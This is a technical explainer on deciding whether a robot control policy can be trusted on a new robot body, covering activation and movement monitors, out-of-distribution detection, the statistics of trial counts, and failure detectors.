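A movement monitor can't replace an activation monitor, because a robot can carry out the wrong command perfectly. If the camera tilts and the policy reaches beside the cup, the arm still moves exactly as commanded. The table compares a movement monitor that reads only the joint sensors with an activation monitor on a policy without memory. The comparison is inferred from how the monitors work, since none of these studies tested both on the same robot.

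| Change | Activation monitor | Movement monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting or tablecloth | May detect it before the robot moves | Misses it |
| Tilted camera | May detect it before the robot moves | Misses it |
| Weaker motor or heavier load | Misses it until the observations become unusual | May detect it in the first movements |
| Longer forearm outside the camera's view | Misses it until the observations become unusual | Misses it if the joints still follow their commands |
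| Damage to a joint the policy doesn't use | Misses it | Misses it |

An activation monitor can also give a warning earlier than a movement monitor. It can score the first image, before the robot has touched anything, while a movement monitor has to wait for the result of a movement. With the Go1, each full comparison takes 3 seconds. If a chunk of actions lasts 0.8 seconds, the four to six chunks that *RoboAda* needs take about 3 to 5 seconds, and an arm could knock over a glass in that time.

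The movements also have to vary enough to distinguish the possible causes. If the policy always commands 2 centimetres and the inferred command is always 1 centimetre, the robot might be halving each command or subtracting 1 centimetre from it. A command of 4 centimetres would show which, because the inferred command would be 2 centimetres if the robot is halving and 3 if it is subtracting.

### The model of normal movement

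Engineers also have to build the model of the old platform, and a poor model makes the monitor useless. The standard Gaussian process flagged 87% of normal walking on the Go1, even though it had the same 10 minutes of data as the better model. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a large prediction error can come from incomplete learning as well as a hidden change. A robot's first left turn might therefore set off an alarm only because the model's training data included no left turns. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording the old robot over the full range of speeds and positions they expect on the new one.

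In return, engineers may be able to keep the model when they change the policy, because the model describes the robot. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on rollouts of one policy and used it unchanged with four others. An activation monitor needs a new reference set for each policy.

Collecting more data won't reveal a change that has no effect on the robot's current movements. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls such a change dormant. For example, a damaged wrist joint has no effect while the policy keeps the wrist still, so the recordings look the same with and without the damage. The damage becomes a problem if a later task requires the robot to turn a key. To find it beforehand, engineers have to move the wrist on purpose.

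## Deciding whether to trust the policy on the new platform

Engineers need to know whether the policy fails rarely enough on the new platform, and only trials on that platform can measure this. Activations are easier to collect and help engineers decide how cautiously to begin those trials and what to watch for. The table lists the steps in order, with the findings at each step that should stop the process until someone resolves them.

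| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the task, the conditions and the tolerable failure rate | People disagree about what counts as a failure, or the rate would take more trials to demonstrate than the engineers can run |
| 2. Replay recordings from the new platform and compare activations | The replay can't reproduce old commands, or the policy's commands on the new recordings are plainly wrong |
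| 3. Run supervised trials, with limits on force, speed and workspace that don't depend on the policy | The robot fails more often than the plan allows, or stays safe only because it keeps hitting the limits |
| 4. Recalibrate the detector | Failures no longer score higher than successes, and safety depends on the alarm |
| 5. Decide | The trials can't rule out a failure rate above the tolerable one |
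| 6. Keep monitoring | Failures or alarms become more frequent, or someone changes the hardware, the task or the weights |

### What counts as a failure

An average failure rate can hide a task that the robot does badly. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot that learns ten tasks, with training that sacrifices sweeping to improve the average. Suppose it fails 50% of the time at sweeping and 5% of the time at each of the other nine tasks. Its average failure rate is 9.5%, but in a home where half the requests are for sweeping, it fails 27.5% of the time. Engineers should therefore set a tolerable failure rate for each task, or weight the tasks by how often people will request them.

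They also have to decide whether a rollout counts as a success if the robot hits something on the way. *The One RING* (2024), by Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues, describes a policy that searches rooms for a named object, trained in simulation on a million random robot bodies with different sizes, centers of rotation and cameras. On a simulated four-legged robot that wasn't among them, the policy found the object in 72% of attempts but avoided collisions in only 48.5%. If both figures come from the same attempts, at least 23.5% of attempts counted as successes despite a collision.

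Some of these collisions may help the policy adapt. In one example, a tall robot with a low camera tried to go under a bed, hit it and then went around it. Such a collision might be acceptable for a light robot in an empty flat, but not for one carrying hot soup.

### When the activations look unfamiliar

A replay sometimes exposes a definite error, such as a mirrored camera image, but often it shows only that the activations on the two platforms differ. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the distance between activations shows only whether the network responds unusually to an input, which doesn't reliably indicate whether the input comes from a different distribution.

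In one study, researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats. The researchers also found that activations vary in many directions unrelated to the shift. Keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing what shift to expect.

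In one of their examples, each data point is a single number. Familiar values average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector fitted only to the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual. But if both kinds of data are equally common, a value of 2 is about 7 times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, while a value of −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar.

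The evidence for these detectors comes from image and text classifiers. Engineers who transfer a policy have an advantage over the detectors because they can record the policy's activations on the new robot and find the directions in which they differ from those on the original robot. However, the largest difference may have nothing to do with the task.

Li and colleagues also recommend deciding whether a network should cope with a shift or detect it, because the two aims can conflict. A policy may handle any tablecloth because its activations don't change with the tablecloth, in which case they can't be used to detect a new one. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about unrelated images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%.

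Unfamiliar activations are therefore a reason to begin the trials with tighter limits, but not to abandon the transfer.

### Familiar or unfamiliar, success or failure

Once the trials begin, engineers can record whether the activations looked familiar and whether the robot succeeded. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which introduced STAC, provides figures for all four combinations. In simulation, two mobile robots closed a box that was either like those in training or had different dimensions. One detector compared the policy's observation embeddings with those from 50 familiar rollouts. The table converts that detector's published error rates into approximate numbers per 100 rollouts.

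| Activations | Outcome | Familiar boxes | Changed boxes | What engineers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | 89 | 0 | The policy works under these conditions, to the extent that the number of trials supports it |
| Familiar | Failure | 7 | 0 | This monitor misses some failures, so safety can't depend on it |
| Unfamiliar | Success | 2 | 41 | The policy may be usable, but the detector needs recalibrating |
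| Unfamiliar | Failure | 2 | 59 | The policy isn't ready, but the shift may not be the cause |

With the changed boxes, the embedding-distance detector raised an alarm in every rollout, including the successful ones, after 1.6 seconds on average. Two detectors that used general-purpose image networks also flagged every success. STAC, which compares successive plans, detected 99% of the failures on these boxes and flagged only 7% of the successes. Embedding distance did much better on another task, pushing a T-shaped block.

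If the activations look familiar but the robot fails, engineers should check how often the policy failed on the old platform. The policy failed 9% of the time even with familiar boxes, so a few such failures may be unrelated to the transfer. If such failures are much more common on the new robot, the cause may be a weaker motor or a heavier load, which a movement monitor might detect.

If the robot fails and the activations are unfamiliar, engineers need to know which came first. Activations that become unfamiliar only after the robot has dropped a cup do little to explain why it dropped the cup. If they were unfamiliar before the failure, engineers can undo one change at a time, for example by moving the camera back to its old position, and check whether the success rate recovers.

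### Judging a shift by its cost

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid the problem of harmless shifts by calling new conditions OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than under the training conditions. The cost of a rollout is between 0 and 1. For grasping, it is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so a new tablecloth is OOD only if it makes the robot more likely to fail.

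The researchers train the policy with a method called PAC-Bayes, which also gives an upper limit C̄ on its expected cost under the training conditions. The limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%. They then run the policy in n new environments and calculate its average cost, C. If C is above C̄, and the true expected cost were no higher than C̄, the chance of an average this high would be at most

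exp(−2n(C − C̄)²).

For a policy that grasped mugs, C̄ was 0.1. If 5 of 10 grasps fail, the formula gives 4%, which is below the usual 5% cut-off, so the method classifies the conditions as OOD. If 4 fail, the formula gives 17% and the method returns "unknown". The formula is cautious because it works for any cost between 0 and 1. When every rollout either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial calculation gives only 1.3% for 4 failures in 10.

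In a second version of the method, engineers set one limit on how often it labels a harmless shift harmful and another on how often it labels a harmful shift harmless. The method guarantees both limits and returns "unknown" when the data aren't clear enough for either label.

In simulation, the researchers tested a drone policy among obstacles arranged in an unfamiliar but no more difficult way. Two standard detectors, which use the network's outputs, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven methods flagged 0.1%. On a real arm, the task-driven methods detected after three attempts that the mug policy couldn't handle bowls. On a real drone, wind of up to about 5 metres a second triggered detection even though the policy's depth images couldn't show it. Without wind, moving from simulation to the real drone didn't trigger detection. The ten real flights through tighter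 gaps were too few for a clear answer.

The guarantee requires independent environments from a fixed distribution and a cost that the robot can measure after each rollout. It also requires a policy trained to have such a limit, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary downloaded VLA. Engineers can still test whether that VLA's failure rate exceeds the tolerable rate from step 1. The main drawback, as Farid and colleagues point out, is that the robot has to fail before the method can detect anything. All their tests on real robots used the body for which they had trained the policy.

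### Running the supervised trials

Some trials may fail, so the limits on force, speed and workspace have to work whatever the policy outputs. They should be enforced in the low-level controller or in separate hardware, and a person should be at the emergency stop. If a limit or a person prevents a failure, the rollout should still count as a policy failure.

Slow trials can hide faults. An arm that responds 0.1 seconds late is half a centimetre out of place when it moves at 5 centimetres a second, but 4 centimetres out of place at 40 centimetres a second. Engineers can raise the speed in stages, but only the trials at the final speed count towards the failure rate at that speed.

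The number of trials depends on the failure rate the engineers want to rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that n successes can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Physical AI* calculates that the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Any failure in those trials raises the bound.

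| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Engineers have to choose the number of trials and the permitted number of failures in advance. If they plan 29 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 46 trials with one failure allowed when they see a failure, a policy with a true failure rate of 10% has a 7.2% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%.

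The same calculation limits what *The One RING* shows about transfer. Eftekhar and colleagues ran their policy, without fine-tuning, on real robots it had never controlled. It did about as well on two of them as policies trained for those robots. This is direct evidence that a frozen policy can work on a new body. The success counts in the table come from the published percentages and the number of tasks.

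| Robot | Successes | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 15 of 18 | 38% |
| Stretch with its factory cameras | 13 of 18 | 50% |
| LoCoBot | 12 of 15 | 44% |

The paper also reports 80% success on a four-legged Unitree Go1, but it describes only 12 tasks, and 80% of 12 isn't a whole number. The researchers didn't measure activations, so the tests can't show whether the policy succeeded because its activations on the new robots were similar to those in training.

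These limits assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies, draws a new starting state and new random noise for every episode. Independence is harder to achieve on a real robot, where, as *Physical AI* warns, trials may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous running. For example, twenty successes in one afternoon with a fresh battery are weak evidence that the policy will work with a worn one.

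The number of different objects can matter more than the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the engineers tested. If a robot lifts three new cups 100 times each without a failure, the sample is still only three cups. By the formula above, that sample can't rule out that the robot would struggle with 63% of cups.

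Simulation can sometimes reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid range for real performance. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, pairing real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones by up to a quarter if their results correlate strongly, but gives no reduction if they hardly correlate. Engineers don't know the correlation on a new robot until they have run some real trials.

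### What an alarm or its absence implies

Engineers can also use the scores from successful trials on the new robot to recalibrate the detector, as long as they let every rollout finish. They then need to know how much an alarm, or a rollout without one, should change their expectations.

Suppose 30 of 100 rollouts fail and a detector catches 80% of the failures. The table compares the results for false alarm rates of 10% and 60% on successful rollouts. The higher rate might occur if engineers kept the old threshold.

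| | 10% false alarms | 60% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | 24 | 24 |
| Successes with an alarm | 7 | 42 |
| Chance of failure after an alarm | 77% | 36% |
| Failures without an alarm | 6 | 6 |
| Successes without an alarm | 63 | 28 |
| Chance of failure without an alarm | 9% | 18% |

An alarm from the second detector barely changes the chance of failure, which is 30% without any detector. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring than with the first detector, because the same six missed failures make up a larger share of the 34 rollouts without an alarm. In the test with changed boxes, every rollout triggered an alarm, so the chance of failure after an alarm was the policy's failure rate in that test, 59%.

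The figures also depend on how often the policy fails. If only 5 of 100 rollouts fail, about 30% of the rollouts that set off the better detector's alarm will be failures, compared with about 1% of those that don't.

A policy that passes strict trials produces few failures for testing the detector, and 59 trials without a failure don't measure how many failures it would catch. Engineers can provoke failures, for example by moving a cup out of reach, but natural failures may look different. On a real-world chair-pushing task, Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model that monitored the robot's progress, and the combination detected all 10 failures they tested. By the same arithmetic as before, that result is consistent with missing as many as 26% of failures.

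### Judging the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the robot as a whole, because a network's mistake matters only if it affects what the robot does. A delivery drone will probably be fine if it fails to notice a distant bird, but it may crash if it misses a nearby tree. The drone can also use data from sensors that the network doesn't have access to, and a robot arm can compare its planned grasp with one from a conventional planning program.

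An alarm can make the robot safer than its policy alone. In the example with 30 failures and 10% false alarms, a safe stop after every alarm would leave 6 failures per 100 rollouts, but would also interrupt 7 rollouts that would have succeeded. If half the correct alarms came too late to prevent a failure, 18 failures would remain.

The response to an alarm can also create new hazards. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that reacts to an unreliable camera by landing on a busy road. A robot arm that cuts its motor power may drop what it is holding. If the engineers rely on the alarm to reach the tolerable failure rate, they need to run enough further trials with the alarm and the response switched on to show that the robot meets that rate.

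After the robot enters service, engineers can review its results in fixed blocks of rollouts. Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 5% and they plan to stop if 4 or more of the 20 rollouts in a block fail. A robot that fails exactly 5% of the time would trigger a stop in 1.6% of blocks, but over ten blocks the chance of at least one stop is 15%. A stop should therefore lead to an investigation and not automatically to a new policy.

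Engineers also have to choose which recordings to keep. Sinha and colleagues note that saving data only after an incident isn't enough, because a reliable robot rarely fails outright even if its networks often make mistakes. Engineers could also keep recordings of alarms and near misses, and a random sample of ordinary rollouts for comparison.

### What a success rate leaves out

Two robots with the same success rate may have needed very different amounts of human help. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, but a person steps in during 10 of those 45. Without that help, it might have succeeded only 35 times.

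Domae and colleagues reviewed nine groups of methods for moving policies between robot bodies. For seven, they couldn't tell from the published papers and supplements how often people had stopped the robot, intervened or helped it recover. They propose an eleven-item report card that covers the old and new robots, what the engineers reused, changed and trained, how they calibrated the robot, how much they ran it beforehand, and how often it needed help. Trials that engineers used to adjust the robot have to stay separate from those that measure its performance.

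They also propose plotting success against a measure of the work done on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations. If one policy reaches 80% success after 10 demonstrations and another after 400, the plot shows this difference, but the final success rate does not.

The last item on the card is the cause of each failure. The policy may misidentify the task, its commands may not match the new controller, the robot may be unable to reach the target, or the movement may go wrong, as when a gripper slips. Knowing the cause helps engineers decide what to fix. If most failures come from a mismatched controller, more training images are unlikely to help. The card has no separate item for a failure detector, so engineers who rely on one should also report its reference set, threshold and alarms.

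### Starting again after fine-tuning

If the policy fails too often, engineers may fine-tune it on data from the new robot. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same input no longer produces the same activations. For example, if a unit's weight on an input of 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the unit's weighted sum rises by 0.8, even though the robot and scene are unchanged. A detector that still uses the old reference set could therefore raise an alarm because of the training alone.

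Engineers can build part of the new reference set without moving the robot, by replaying their recordings through the fine-tuned network. They still need successful rollouts of the fine-tuned policy to set the threshold, because that policy moves the robot differently and leads it into different situations. This applies even if the detector reads a frozen image encoder, since the encoder receives different images. A failure probe also needs retraining, because the direction that used to indicate failure may no longer do so.

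A policy's outputs can also change meaning on a new platform. When Eftekhar and colleagues fine-tuned their policy for the LoCoBot, they reassigned the command for a 6-degree turn so that it tilted the camera by 30 degrees. A detector that had learned how often the robot normally turns would count every tilt as a turn.

Earlier trials don't count towards the new policy's failure rate either, because fine-tuning a policy on one task can make it worse at another. The engineers also can't count the rollouts they used for fine-tuning, since the policy has already learned from them.

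Showing that fine-tuning helped takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number by checking results as they come in, with a method that allows for repeated checks, and by using more informative scores than success or failure. For example, a robot that lifts the cup but misses the shelf could score higher than one that never touches the cup. These comparisons can show that the fine-tuned policy is better than the old one, but engineers still have to test whether it fails rarely enough to use.
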